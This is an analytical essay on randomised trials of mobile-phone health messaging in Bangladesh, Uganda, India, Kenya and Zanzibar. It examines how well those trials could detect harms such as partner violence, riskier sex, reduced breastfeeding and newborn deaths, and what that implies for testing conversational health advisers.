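Reiss and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation because the p-value of 0.03 for physical violence "equates to a 1 in 33 chance". This slightly misstates the p-value, which means that if the calls had no effect, about one trial in 33 would still show a gap at least this big. The team also tested three kinds of violence. If these were unrelated, at least one would show such a gap by chance in nearly 9% of trials. They are surely related, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but chance is still a more serious possibility than "1 in 33" suggests.

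The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. With this many women and 6.5% of the control group reporting violence, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate roughly doubled. An increase to 8.5% would have reached statistical significance less than one time in five. Small trials that detect a harm tend to overestimate it, because a smaller estimate would not have been statistically significant. The best explanation of the Bangladeshi figures is probably a real increase that was smaller than the odds ratio of 1.97 implies.

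The team acted without certainty because the calls had brought no benefit to weigh against the risk. After analysing the four-month results, it informed the four ethics committees that had approved the study. A survey planned for 12 months did not take place, because contact from researchers might itself have been part of the danger, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted.

In 2017 the researchers held longer interviews with a small number of participants. None of these women blamed the study for any conflict, but they said that couples often shared phones, and there was some evidence that husbands monitored calls. The lack of reported conflict is hard to interpret, because a woman endangered by the calls might well have declined to meet a researcher in person.

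Many trials have a data monitoring committee, an independent group that looks at results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Reiss and colleagues decided in their protocol that they did not need one, because the risks of a phone service were "known to be minimal". They relied instead on women to mention problems in the follow-up interviews or to ring the study team, which has the same weakness as the open question. But a committee alone would not have helped much, because the two-week interview dealt only with contraception, and by the time anyone asked a woman about violence, her four months of calls were over. To protect the women in the trial, and not just future users, the team would have needed both a committee and earlier questions about violence.

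### The Uganda trial

The Ugandan service, 6001, was more like a conversational adviser than the Bangladeshi calls were, because users chose what to ask. Google, the Grameen Technology Center and the phone company MTN launched it in June 2009. The software searched each question for trigger words and sent back one of about 500 prepared answers, in English or Luganda. For example, a user who asked whether urinating after sex kills sperm would learn that it does not prevent pregnancy but family planning does, and could then choose from a menu of related topics. Of the answers, 31% were to questions about the body and sexuality, 10% to questions about HIV, and 8% to questions about the health of mothers and newborns.

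Anyone with a phone could use the service, so Jamison, Karlan and Raffler, in *Mixed-Method Evaluation of a Passive mHealth Sexual Information Texting Service in Uganda*, randomised its promotion. They divided 60 villages into two groups of 30. Between August and October 2009, marketing teams visited the trading centres of one group three to six times, for a full day each time, to demonstrate the service and hand out flyers. The other villages got no visits and little advertising.

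Interviewers surveyed 1,791 people in February 2009, before the launch, and 2,424 people a year later. About half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey. All were aged 18 to 35, had at least six years of schooling and lived in a household with an MTN phone. By the second survey, 40% of people in the promoted villages had used 6001, against 7% in the comparison villages. Half of the users in the promoted villages had sent four messages or fewer, and traffic dropped sharply once the marketers left.

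People in the promoted villages knew no more about HIV and contraception, and their attitudes to condoms were no better. Their sexual behaviour seemed riskier. An index of infidelity, number and type of partners, contraception and condom use, in which lower scores mean riskier behaviour, was 0.11 standard deviations lower in the promoted villages (p = 0.017). The paper's main results table gives 0.01, evidently a misprint, since the same table gives 0.16 for men and 0.07 for women. People in the promoted villages also rated themselves as running more risks than people in the other villages did. Yet the share who had had sex in the past year was about four percentage points lower overall, and six points lower among women.

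The most striking numbers come from two methods designed to let people answer embarrassing questions without revealing their individual answers. For infidelity, interviewers read half the respondents four harmless statements and asked how many were true, but not which ones. The other half heard the same four plus a fifth, that the respondent had been unfaithful in the past three months. If the first half reported 2.00 true statements on average and the second half 2.12, then about 12% of the second half had been unfaithful, but nobody could tell which people. For sexual partners, respondents rolled a die, added the number of partners they had had in the past three months, and reported only the total. Subtracting 3.5, the average roll, from the average total gives the average number of partners.

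Interviewers asked the people who did not get the indirect version the same questions directly. Each pair of figures below lists the comparison villages first and the promoted villages second.

| Past three months | Asked directly | Asked indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, everyone | 14%, 13% | 12%, 27% |
| Unfaithful, men | 20%, 20% | 18%, 27% |
| Unfaithful, women | 8%, 6% | 7%, 27% |
| Partners, everyone | 1.13, 1.20 | 0.62, 0.85 |
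| Partners, men | 1.17, 1.32 | 0.63, 1.04 |
| Partners, women | 1.09, 1.08 | 0.61, 0.69 |

Indirect questioning indicated that people in the promoted villages were more than twice as likely to have been unfaithful (p = 0.02) and had more partners (p = 0.04). When asked directly, they gave almost the same answers as everyone else. Jamison and colleagues take this to mean that behaviour had become riskier but people felt no freer to admit it to an interviewer.

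The researchers suggest an explanation they call sexual sorting. After the second survey, they held eight group discussions and 39 individual interviews with users in the promoted villages. Men and women described wives who had learned from 6001 about the dangers of an unfaithful husband and then insisted on fidelity and HIV tests. Some husbands agreed. When others refused, their wives stopped sleeping with them, and the men sought sex elsewhere. If this is right, accurate answers made some women safer but exposed other people to more risk, including some who had never texted the service.

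### How much the Ugandan evidence can support

When interviewers asked users how useful the service's information had been, 73% of those who answered called it very useful and another 19% called it useful. But only 277 people answered, while the survey and MTN's records together identified 574 users. The ratings probably leave out people who had tried 6001 once and forgotten it, or had been put off.

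Most people in the promoted villages had used the service in Luganda, and some users complained in interviews that the Luganda version often answered the wrong question. Even so, 91% of those who mainly used that version called the information useful or very useful.

The case that 6001 made sex riskier depends heavily on the indirect questions, and there are reasons to distrust them here. They are meant to draw out behaviour that people hide, so they should reveal more partners than direct questions do. Instead they revealed fewer in both groups of villages, by about half a partner per person in the comparison villages and a third of a partner in the promoted ones, far more than chance would explain. Perhaps some respondents reported the number on the die and forgot to add anything to it. If that mistake was more common in the comparison villages, it could have produced the apparent difference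 in partners by itself.

In the comparison villages, people admitted to as much infidelity when asked directly as when asked indirectly. In the promoted villages, they seem to have hidden half of it when asked directly. If both results are right, the promotion made people more unfaithful and also more secretive. That is possible if people learned from 6001 what a responsible person is supposed to say, but these would be large effects for a median of four texts.

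The figures for men and women also don't fit sexual sorting well. If husbands were looking for sex elsewhere, infidelity should have risen mainly among men. The indirect estimate of infidelity rose by 20 percentage points among women and by nine among men, and the rise among men could be due to chance. But the number of partners rose clearly among men and hardly at all among women, so the two measures conflict on whose behaviour changed.

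The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Only about a third more people used 6001 in the promoted villages than in the others, so if only users had changed, nearly half of those extra users would have had to become unfaithful because of it. The effect could have spread to people who never texted, as sexual sorting implies. Interviewers spoke to one person per household, who may often have been a user's husband. But the trial has no direct evidence that the effect spread this way.

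The behaviour index is not independent support, because it seems to pool direct and indirect answers and would share any fault in the indirect ones. Its infidelity and partner components each cover about 2,200 people, but interviewers asked only about 1,240 people directly. The index is also one of ten outcomes in the main results table, which gives separate estimates for men and women too. Jamison and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests. A strict correction for ten outcomes would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and the index, with a p-value of 0.017, would miss it. That correction is too harsh because some of the outcomes overlap. However, the researchers were also looking for an improvement, and they developed their explanation for the opposite result afterwards.

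Because of these problems, the rise in risky sex is only a possibility, though one worth testing again. The finding that knowledge did not improve, despite such high ratings, is more reliable because it does not depend on participants reporting affairs.

Objective tests would have helped. In *Effectiveness of a behavioural intervention delivered by text messages (safetxt)*, Free and colleagues (2022) sent a year of texts promoting safer sex to about half of 6,248 young people in the United Kingdom, all of whom had recently had chlamydia, gonorrhoea or a related infection. The main outcome was a new laboratory-confirmed infection. The texts increased reported condom use but did not reduce infections. A correction published nine days after the paper reported more infections in the group that got the texts. A trial relying on reported condom use would have counted the service as a success.

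Jamison and colleagues also could not trace the harm, if there was one, to particular answers. Privacy rules let them see only the topic of each answer, and about a third of the answers were labeled "miscellaneous" or had no category. Because of privacy and intellectual property concerns, they could test only informally whether answers matched questions. In a trial of a language-model adviser with the same restrictions, researchers could detect a difference between two groups but could not find out which advice had caused it.

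### How seldom trials looked for harm

The Bangladesh trial followed a similar one in Cambodia, in which recorded calls linked to counsellors raised the use of implants and intrauterine devices from 9% to 29% among women who had had abortions. The Cambodian researchers reported no adverse outcomes. But the principal investigator told Reiss and colleagues that interviewers had checked by asking the women a single open question, almost the same one that had elicited no reports of violence in Bangladesh. The Cambodian calls may have been safer, since they led quickly to a human counsellor, but the trial's method could not have shown whether they were.

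In Tajikistan, McCarthy, Ahamed and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial of an intervention delivered by mobile phone app*, did ask participants directly about physical violence. They randomised 573 people aged 16 to 24 to receive phone app messages about either contraception or taking part in the trial. Four months later, 4 of 470 said they had experienced physical violence since joining, three in the contraception group and one in the control group. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.57), but a rough interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.3 to about 30, so the data are also compatible with a large increase.

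The trial was a poor test of effects on partner violence for two further reasons. About 94% of the participants were unmarried, and the app itself mistakenly included just under a third of the contraception material, so both groups received some of it. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess the app's effect on partner violence. They still write that the messages do not appear to cause harm and count this in favour of sending them, but four reports are too few to support that conclusion.

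Reiss and colleagues looked for evidence from other trials of phone services for contraception. The researchers in one American trial said that participants had reported no adverse events but did not explain how they had asked. Eight other papers did not mention conflict or violence. Of the comparable trials they discuss, only the Tajik one included a direct question.

Evidence on unintended effects was even scarcer in maternal and child health. Cochrane, an international network that compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence, published two on targeted phone messages in 2020, both based on searches up to August 2017. One of them, *Communicating to pregnant woman and parents through their mobile devices*, covers 27 trials with 17,463 participants. None of the trials reported data on unintended consequences. Some of the researchers may have asked about harm and left out the answers, but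 a reader can't tell those trials from ones where nobody asked.

Its companion, Cochrane's *Communicating to young people and adults through their mobile devices*, covers 40 trials on sexual and reproductive health, with 26,854 participants. Few of these reported on unintended consequences either. In one, a participant withdrew because the messages could have revealed an HIV infection the person had kept secret. Both sets of reviewers urge future researchers to measure partner violence and breaches of confidentiality.

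A large trial can measure such effects. Free and colleagues named partner violence as a safety outcome in the British trial, along with road traffic incidents, presumably because people read texts while driving or crossing the street. Maternal programmes have been slower to adopt the practice. The PROMPTS trial began more than two years after the results from Bangladesh appeared, but it measured neither violence nor husbands' reactions.

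## Null results and partial exposure: the Kilkari trial in India

Most of the comparisons in the Kilkari trial showed no clear difference between women who got the calls and women who did not. How strongly such a result suggests that a service is harmless depends on the width of the confidence interval and on how many people heard the advice.

In late 2018 LeFevre and colleagues randomised 5,095 pregnant women in four districts of Madhya Pradesh, in central India, assigning 2,695 to receive up to 72 weekly calls and 2,400 to receive none. About a year after the births, interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in asked 4,423 of the women about feeding, contraception, vaccines and other topics. The table shows the main outcome, exclusive breastfeeding, and the clearest differences in what families did.

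| Outcome | Message group | Control group | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive breastfeeding to six months | 10.8% | 10.4% | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.23) |
| Breastfeeding immediately after birth | 68.3% | 71.7% | 0.96 (0.92 to 1.00) |
| Reversible modern contraception since the birth | 33.7% | 30.0% | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.21) |
| Woman or partner sterilised since the birth | 12.9% | 14.9% | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97) |
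| Vaccines due at ten weeks | 74.8% | 72.0% | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.07) |

### What the interval leaves open

The interval for the calls' effect on exclusive breastfeeding runs from a 12% relative fall, which would take the rate from 10.4% of mothers to about 9.2%, to a rise to about 12.8%. It excludes the gain of five percentage points that the planners had hoped for, but it doesn't rule out harm. If a 12% fall held for all of the programme's first ten million subscribers, about 125,000 fewer babies would have been exclusively breastfed.

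Before they see the data, researchers have to decide how large a possible fall in an outcome is tolerable. They can set a harm margin, which is the largest worsening they are willing not to rule out. The Kilkari result, which leaves open a fall of up to 1.2 percentage points, would satisfy a margin of two points but fail a margin of one. LeFevre and colleagues described no such margin. Choosing one now would prove little, since anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin that makes the result look safe or worrying.

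### Why the trial found 10% and a national survey 58%

The trial's planners had expected 58% of the control group to breastfeed exclusively, the rate India's National Family Health Survey had reported for Madhya Pradesh in 2015–16. The measured rate was 10.4%. Mothers' habits had probably not changed that much in a few years, and most of the gap seems to come from differences in how the survey and the trial defined exclusive breastfeeding.

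LeFevre and colleagues counted a mother as breastfeeding exclusively only if she said she had done so for six months and that in that time she had never given the baby water, honey, animal milk, formula, tea, nutmeg or *janam ghutti*, a herbal tonic. Many mothers who thought of themselves as breastfeeding exclusively had given at least one of these.

The survey figure also covers a different group. According to *Another voice in the crowd*, the interview study that accompanied the trial, the figure is for babies who were under six months old at the time, so a three-week-old who would get her first water a month later still counted as exclusively breastfed. In a hypothetical population where a sixth of all babies get their first water in each of their first six months, about half of the babies under six months would be living on breast milk alone at any moment, but none would do so for the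 full six months.

The stricter definition helps detect harm because it counts the spoonful of tonic that a general question misses. Its serious weakness is that nine in ten mothers already did not meet it, so there were few whose status bad advice could change. If a mother already gave her baby water and then added honey because a chatbot recommended it, the figure would stay the same. Researchers looking for harm would need to count each substance separately, and preferably record the baby's age when it was first given.

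### From the phone to the listener

In the message group, someone answered at least one call on 95% of the numbers, but the audience then shrank. Between the first and last interviews, 44% of the women in the trial changed their SIM card, and those in the message group who did so stopped receiving calls. Delivery also became less reliable when a big Indian phone company that Kilkari depended on went bankrupt.

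LeFevre and colleagues report that 65% of subscribers listened to more than half of the content of the calls they answered, and 31% to more than three-quarters. These percentages exclude unanswered calls, so a woman who answered two calls, heard both to the end and then changed her number would be among the 65%.

The researchers' measure of exposure to a single topic was more demanding. A woman counted as exposed to the messages on reversible contraception if her phone had played at least half of the ten and a half minutes of audio on the topic, which was spread over seven calls. The averages in the paper imply that only about one in five women in the message group reached this threshold, and about three in ten reached the threshold for exclusive breastfeeding.

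Losses on this scale were normal for Kilkari. In *Assessing exposure to Kilkari*, Bashingwa, Mohan and colleagues (2021) analysed a year of call records from 13 states. Two-thirds of call attempts never reached the handset, but the system dialled each number up to nine times a week, and someone eventually answered 75% of the scheduled messages. About 48% of the answered calls played at least halfway, so roughly 36% of the scheduled messages were at least half played. This figure overstates exposure, because the national programme dropped subscribers who seldom listened. The programme retained 39% of new subscribers, according to *Optimising the reach of mobile health messaging programmes*.

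Exposure was also unequal within the trial's message group. Mohan, Scott and colleagues (2021) found in *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours* that the poorest women, those without schooling and those from the most disadvantaged castes and tribes were less likely to hear half of the content. By the fifth attempt, the system had reached 60% of the richest fifth of subscribers and 40% of the poorest fifth. An error in the messages would therefore have reached the poorest families least often, and any harm it did them would have been especially hard to detect in the average.

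Even when a call played to the end, the woman may not have been the one listening. The interview study covered 29 families whose phones showed medium to very high levels of listening. In about a third of them the woman heard most of the calls, in another third her husband did, and in most of the rest they each heard some. In one family the listener was the woman's father-in-law, who lived in the next compound and told nobody about the calls. Only two couples said they had ever discussed what a call was about.

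It is hard to establish who owns a phone because spouses can give conflicting answers. Bashingwa, Mohan and colleagues (2023), in *Can we design the next generation of digital health communication programs*, grouped couples from the trial by their access to phones. In one group of 666 couples, 38% of the women said they owned a phone they did not share and another 22% said they owned one and shared it, but none of their husbands reported that his wife owned a phone.

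Without records of how many messages people received, a null result is almost impossible to interpret. The trial's protocol, *Are stage-based health information messages effective and good value for money* (LeFevre, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), describes a similar service in Ghana, where pregnant women received a quarter or less of the messages meant for them. If researchers had measured only outcomes there, they would probably have found no effect and concluded that such messages do not influence behaviour. Likewise, a trial of dangerous messages would find no harm if hardly anyone received them.

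### Heard but not followed

Some families in the interview study heard the calls on breastfeeding but kept giving their babies water and *ghutti*, a tonic. Most of these families believed they were following the advice rather than rejecting it. They took "only breast milk" to mean breast milk as the main food, and they didn't count water or *ghutti* as food, so they thought both were allowed. All but one of the 29 families in the study had given a baby under six months something besides breast milk.

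Some listeners still heard what they expected to hear when interviewers replayed the recordings. One grandmother listened to Dr Anita warn against *ghutti* and said immediately afterwards that the doctor had recommended it. A husband had fed his child the thin water left from boiling lentils because he remembered a call mentioning it, but the call had told parents to avoid it. One woman said the language was easy to understand but could not explain the Hindi term for family planning.

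Families also had other reasons to follow custom. Babies often had diarrhoea or coughs, and families credited the tonic with keeping the illness mild. Mothers-in-law recommended it. One young mother had mentioned Dr Anita's advice to her mother-in-law and lost the argument. She told the interviewer that she did not know why the doctor objected to *ghutti*.

A listener can ask a conversational adviser for its reasons, which she could not do with a Kilkari recording. This might make the adviser's advice more persuasive than Kilkari's, whether the advice is good or bad. Families also absorbed the messages that agreed with what they already did and overlooked those that did not. Kilkari's failure to change an entrenched practice is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an adviser wrongly endorsed one, for example by telling a hesitant mother that giving her baby a little water does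 no harm.

### Estimating the effect on people who listened

An average over everyone assigned to the calls understates the effect on those who heard them. But comparing women who listened with women who didn't introduces bias, because families that keep one number and a charged phone are better off to begin with and would probably have vaccinated more of their children anyway. Among children in families that had heard at least half of the relevant content, 84.6% had the measles vaccine, compared with 82.0% of all the other children in the trial. In the randomised comparison, coverage was lower in the message group (81.5%) than in the control group (83.0%), a difference that could be chance. Some of the largest gains in the trial paper, such as 15.8 percentage points higher contraceptive use among the poorest women, come from comparing listeners with non-listeners.

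An instrumental-variable estimate starts from the randomised groups instead. Suppose that using a service changes the risk of some outcome by *h* percentage points, and that being assigned to it raises the share of people who use it by *d*. The two groups will then differ by *d* × *h*, and dividing by *d* recovers *h*:

effect on users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in use between the groups

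In a hypothetical trial, assignment to a conversational adviser raises its use by 20 percentage points, from 10% of mothers to 30%. Among users, the adviser causes an extra five in every hundred to keep a sick baby at home. The share of mothers who do so will then differ between the groups by 0.20 × 5, or one percentage point. Dividing that difference by 0.20 recovers the five-point effect among users.

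The trial has to detect the one-point difference before anyone can do this simple arithmetic. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. If about 20% of mothers would keep a sick baby at home anyway, a trial with roughly 1,000 women in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. For the same chance of detecting a one-point difference, it would need roughly 25,000 in each group.

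Dividing the estimated effect by the share of mothers exposed scales up the confidence interval along with the estimate, so it does not recover the precision lost to partial exposure. LeFevre and colleagues' instrumental-variable estimate for exclusive breastfeeding is a relative risk of 1.10, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.81. The data are therefore compatible with a one-third fall in exclusive breastfeeding among mothers whose phones played the messages.

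The method also rests on assumptions that randomisation alone does not guarantee. Assignment must change use of the service and must not discourage anyone who would otherwise have used it. One person's use must not affect another person's outcome, which is doubtful when the outcome is violence by a husband or infection from a partner. Most importantly, assignment must affect the outcome only through use as the researchers define it.

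Kilkari probably broke this last rule. A woman whose phone had played four minutes of advice on contraception counted as unexposed, although those four minutes might have persuaded her. If they did, the formula attributes her change in behaviour to the women above the threshold. The trial's instrumental-variable estimate for reversible contraception is a relative risk of 1.72 (1.06 to 2.77). At face value, this means that about five minutes of recorded advice raised use from around 30% to around 50%. More likely, a larger number of people, including husbands and women below the threshold, each responded a little. In a study of harm, the same mistake would exaggerate the danger to heavy users and miss the danger to everyone else.

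### Services that anyone can use

Researchers could withhold Kilkari from the control group because they controlled the list of phone numbers. They can't withhold a public chatbot, but they can randomise its promotion across places, as the Ugandan team did with 6001, and compare everyone in the promoted places with everyone elsewhere. This is called an encouragement design, and it uses the same formula, with promotion in place of assignment.

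Its weakness is that it dilutes the effect. Promotion raised the use of 6001 from 7% to 40%, a difference of 33 points, so an effect on users would show up at a third of its size and take about nine times the sample to detect. With a popular chatbot, the difference in use would be much smaller. If 60% of the comparison group already use it and encouragement brings the other group to 70%, a harm of five points among users becomes half a point. Detecting that takes a sample 100 times as large as in a trial where everyone in one group uses the service and nobody in the other does. Effort is usually better spent on widening the gap in use than on recruiting, since doubling the gap cuts the required sample to a quarter.

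The estimate also applies only to people whom the encouragement persuaded. Women who try a chatbot only after a demonstration and a flyer may ask it idle questions. Those who would have used it anyway, such as a mother whose baby has a fever at night, use it in both groups and so don't affect the difference between them. The encouragement also must not change health behaviour directly. If the people promoting an adviser mention newborn danger signs, they may prompt mothers to visit the clinic, and the formula will count those visits as an effect of the adviser.

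### Breastfeeding soon after birth

One difference went clearly against the programme's aims. In the message group, 68.3% of mothers said they had breastfed immediately after the birth, compared with 71.7% in the control group (p = 0.027). The paper's text reports this p-value for normal deliveries, but its table reports it for all births. For normal deliveries alone, the table gives 72.1% in the message group and 75.1% in the control group (p = 0.052).

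Chance may well explain the unwelcome result for immediate breastfeeding. The paper's outcome tables contain nearly 130 comparisons between the randomised groups. If Kilkari had no effect, we would expect about six of these to have a p-value below 0.05, with about three in the unwelcome direction. Nine had p-values below 0.05, and only the one for immediate breastfeeding was plainly unwelcome. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.0004, which none of the results meets.

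That calculation treats immediate breastfeeding as one of many outcomes, but the trial's plans gave it more weight. LeFevre and colleagues write in the trial paper that their protocol had not emphasised early or immediate breastfeeding as a primary or secondary outcome, yet the protocol lists early breastfeeding among its three primary outcomes and immediate breastfeeding among its secondary ones. Even if the result were counted as one of three primary outcomes, it would narrowly miss a strict threshold of about 0.017, but readers could not dismiss it as a stray finding.

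The calls also had no obvious way to cause the fall in early breastfeeding. Only two of the 72 mentioned it, and both encouraged it. Clinic staff strongly influence when a baby first feeds. The share of mothers who fed their babies colostrum, the first milk, was the same in both groups. Perhaps the calls instead changed how mothers answered, since a woman who had learned that "immediately" means within the hour might be stricter about what she reported a year later. The difference is probably due to chance or reporting, but it is a reason for the next trial of such calls to name early breastfeeding as a safety outcome beforehand and ask about it within days of the birth.

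The uneven treatment of good and bad results is a bigger problem than this one figure. The protocol had no provision for an adverse finding, and the trial paper states that no harms were anticipated in either group. Its abstract reports the gain in ten-week vaccination, with a p-value of 0.048, and states that other maternal and child health outcomes did not differ significantly. It does not mention immediate breastfeeding, which had a smaller p-value.

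Later work repeated this selection. LeFevre, Mendiratta and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme*, estimated that Kilkari had saved 13,842 lives. The figure comes from a model, not a count of deaths, and the model used only the trial behaviours that differed significantly between the groups. The paper names contraception, sterilisation and ten-week vaccination, but not immediate breastfeeding, which also differed significantly. Selecting only significant differences favours overestimates, and if unwelcome results are also left out, the model can hardly produce anything but lives saved.

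The trial also produced some evidence, apparently unintended, on whether a phone service draws people away from health workers. More women in the message group than in the control group knew that they should ask a health provider about family planning (83.8% against 80.4%), but about the same share had asked (28.7% against 28.6%). Slightly fewer had sought advice from anyone on breastfeeding (23.0% against 25.2%) or talked with a community health worker about infant feeding in the past month (19.4% against 21.3%). Both of these gaps could easily be due to chance, but they are relevant to chatbots because Kilkari's messages included advice to consult health workers, and a chatbot that answers every question itself gives its users less reason to do so.

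### Fewer sterilisations

The fall in sterilisation, from 14.9% of couples to 12.9% (p = 0.016), is better supported than the fall in immediate breastfeeding. It is harder to say whether the fall in sterilisation was a harm, because some couples seem to have exchanged one method for another. Over the same period, the use of reversible methods rose by 3.7 percentage points, mostly because of condoms, and the share of women who had used any method since the birth hardly differed (60.3% against 58.4%).

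Forgoing sterilisation could harm a woman who was certain she wanted no more children, because condoms fail more often and she may face a pregnancy she had meant to prevent. But families in the interview study said that health workers promoted female sterilisation and little else, and Mohan and colleagues note that this effort is aimed largely at the poor. If a woman in this position first learned from the calls that she had other choices, forgoing the operation could be a benefit of the programme. Other women might have only postponed it, since the interviews took place only about a year after the birth.

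The percentages are the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to ask each woman whether she wanted more children and whether anyone had pressed her to have the operation, and then follow her long enough to learn of any unwanted pregnancy.

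## Deaths and other rare outcomes: what a trial's size can reveal

Mobile WACh NEO, the Kenyan service in which nurses answered mothers' texts, is one of very few phone programmes that researchers have tested for an effect on newborn deaths. Between September 2020 and February 2023 they followed 5,020 women from six clinics and hospitals, sent the texts to half of them, and counted babies' deaths in the first 28 days of life. Deaths are hard to misreport and are indisputably a harm, but newborn deaths are rare enough that a trial of this size can miss a large rise or fall.

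### The Mobile WACh NEO result

The research group's summary, Global WACh's *Mobile WACh NEO trial results on the impact of interactive text communication* (2025), says that the service did not reduce newborn deaths but did increase care-seeking. Peng and colleagues, many of whom ran the trial, write that the main analysis showed no significant differences in outcomes. Perhaps the two statements use different significance thresholds. Because the trial had 11 secondary outcomes, the team had planned to lower the threshold for them from 0.05 to 0.0045, and an increase in care-seeking could be significant at the first threshold but not the second.

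Peng and colleagues report in a secondary analysis that 1.8% of babies in the message group died within 28 days. Another secondary analysis, a master's thesis by Schultes (2023), *Cofactors of neonatal mortality and hospitalization in western Kenya*, reports that 38 of 2,451 died in the control group, or about 1.6%. The two analyses excluded slightly different women, so their rates can be compared only roughly. The relative risk is about 1.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 1.8. The service could have reduced newborn deaths by a quarter, increased them by four-fifths, or had any effect in between.

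The planners had expected 23 deaths per 1,000 births in the control group, and their sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a fall of nearly half. Fewer babies died than they expected, which made the trial less able to detect a change in deaths. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if deaths rose by about three-quarters.

Most of the deaths also happened before texting could make much difference. About 98% of the women gave birth in a health facility, and 23 of the 38 babies who died in the control group died before going home. That leaves 15 deaths that a mother's decision to seek care might have prevented. In the trial's registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah, the team acknowledges that the study was too small to detect a difference in deaths after discharge, which the service was designed to prevent.

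The same problem would probably have hidden a harm. Suppose bad advice had doubled the deaths after discharge, from 15 to 30. A comparison of all newborn deaths would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the increase, because the 23 early deaths add only random variation. Counting only deaths after discharge would have raised the chance to about 60%.

The registry entry lists three other limits. The team had limited access to facility records, which made it hard to establish the details of mothers' and babies' care. Nurses replied mostly during the day, so a mother whose baby stopped feeding at ten at night had to decide what to do without them. A chatbot would answer her at once, so both its benefits and its harms could be concentrated in hours that this trial hardly tested. The team also randomised individual women at the same clinics, so women in the control group may have picked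 up advice from women who got the texts. If a fifth of the control group had in effect received the service, any difference between the groups would have shrunk by a fifth, and detecting it would have required over 50% more women.

The trial retained 99.3% of its participants, and high retention matters more when the outcome is rare. Nurses phoned women who missed a visit, then tried their relatives and friends. If the trial had lost 5% of the control group, about 125 women, there would have been three times as many missing babies as known deaths. Unger, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Participant retention in mobile WACh NEO*, point out that poor retention has made it hard to tell whether similar programmes work.

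### An earlier trial in Zanzibar

A smaller trial had produced a much more hopeful result. Lund, Rasch and colleagues (2014), in *Mobile Phone Intervention Reduces Perinatal Mortality in Zanzibar*, randomised 24 clinics and followed 2,550 pregnant women in 2009 and 2010. Women at 12 of the clinics got automated texts about danger signs and appointments. The project also gave them a small voucher for calling their midwife, and gave the midwife a phone. Perinatal deaths, meaning stillbirths and deaths in the first week, were about half as common in the message group (25 against 44; odds ratio 0.50, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.93).

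Yet in each group, 18 babies were born alive but died within 42 days. Subtracting stillbirths from perinatal deaths shows how both results can be true.

| | Message group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All births | 1,300 | 1,236 |
| Stillbirths | 22 | 32 |
| Deaths known to be in the first week | 3 | 12 |
| Other deaths within 42 days | 15 | 6 |
| Total deaths | 40 | 50 |

The message group had fewer deaths in the first week and more in the next row. That row apparently includes nine babies with no recorded date of death, whom Lund and colleagues left out of the perinatal count. If all nine were in the message group and died in their first week, the comparison would be 34 against 44, a gap that chance could easily explain. The total, which does not depend on dates, gives a relative risk of about 0.76, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.1 even before allowing for the similarity between women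 at the same clinic.

There are other reasons for caution. The team calculated its sample size for clinic visits and skilled attendance at birth, not deaths, and registered the trial only after enrolling the women. Clinic staff who knew which group each woman was in recorded many of the outcomes. The 82 women who withdrew or could not be reached outnumbered the 69 perinatal deaths, and Lund and colleagues note that these women were likely to have had worse outcomes. The team asks for confirmation from trials planned around perinatal deaths.

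A plausible explanation for the result is that skilled staff attended more births. A doctor, nurse or midwife was present at 60% of births in the message group and 47% in the control group. But the increase was statistically significant only among urban women, and its size there is very uncertain (odds ratio 5.73, confidence interval 1.51 to 21.81). In the Kenyan trial, Mobile WACh NEO, nearly everyone already gave birth in a facility, so texts could hardly have saved lives by getting more women skilled care. It therefore doesn't refute the Zanzibar trial, but it doesn't support the idea that texting halves deaths in general either.

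The Zanzibar trial is weak evidence that texts and vouchers helped around the time of birth, and it provides very little evidence about advice to mothers at home with a newborn. If the numbers had been reversed, with 44 deaths in the message group and 25 in the control group, a government might well have shut the programme down, even though the evidence would have had the same faults.

For years, there was little other evidence to compare with that trial. A systematic review, *mHealth interventions to reduce maternal and child mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found only two trials that reported on newborn deaths, including that one. The other tested a "safe delivery" app at 73 Ethiopian health facilities, and its reduction in perinatal deaths (odds ratio 0.76) was not statistically significant.

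### How many births a trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of births, *n*, that each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the risk of death in the control group and *p*₂ the risk in the group given the service. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power. About 24 of every 1,000 babies born alive in southern and eastern Africa in 2019 died within 28 days, so *p*₁ is 0.024. If an adviser doubled the risk, *p*₂ would be 0.048. The part in square brackets comes to 0.0691. Dividing that by 0.024² gives 120, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 940 births in each group.

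Smaller increases take far more births.

| Increase in newborn deaths | Deaths per 1,000 births | Extra deaths per 10,000 births | Births needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48 | 240 | 940 |
| 50% | 36 | 120 | 3,200 |
| 20% | 28.8 | 48 | 17,500 |
| 10% | 26.4 | 24 | 67,000 |

A 20% increase in deaths would mean about one additional death in every 200 births. If the 750,000 women who had joined PROMPTS by late 2021 each had one baby, that would be 3,600 additional deaths. A trial with 2,500 births in each group would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting such an increase.

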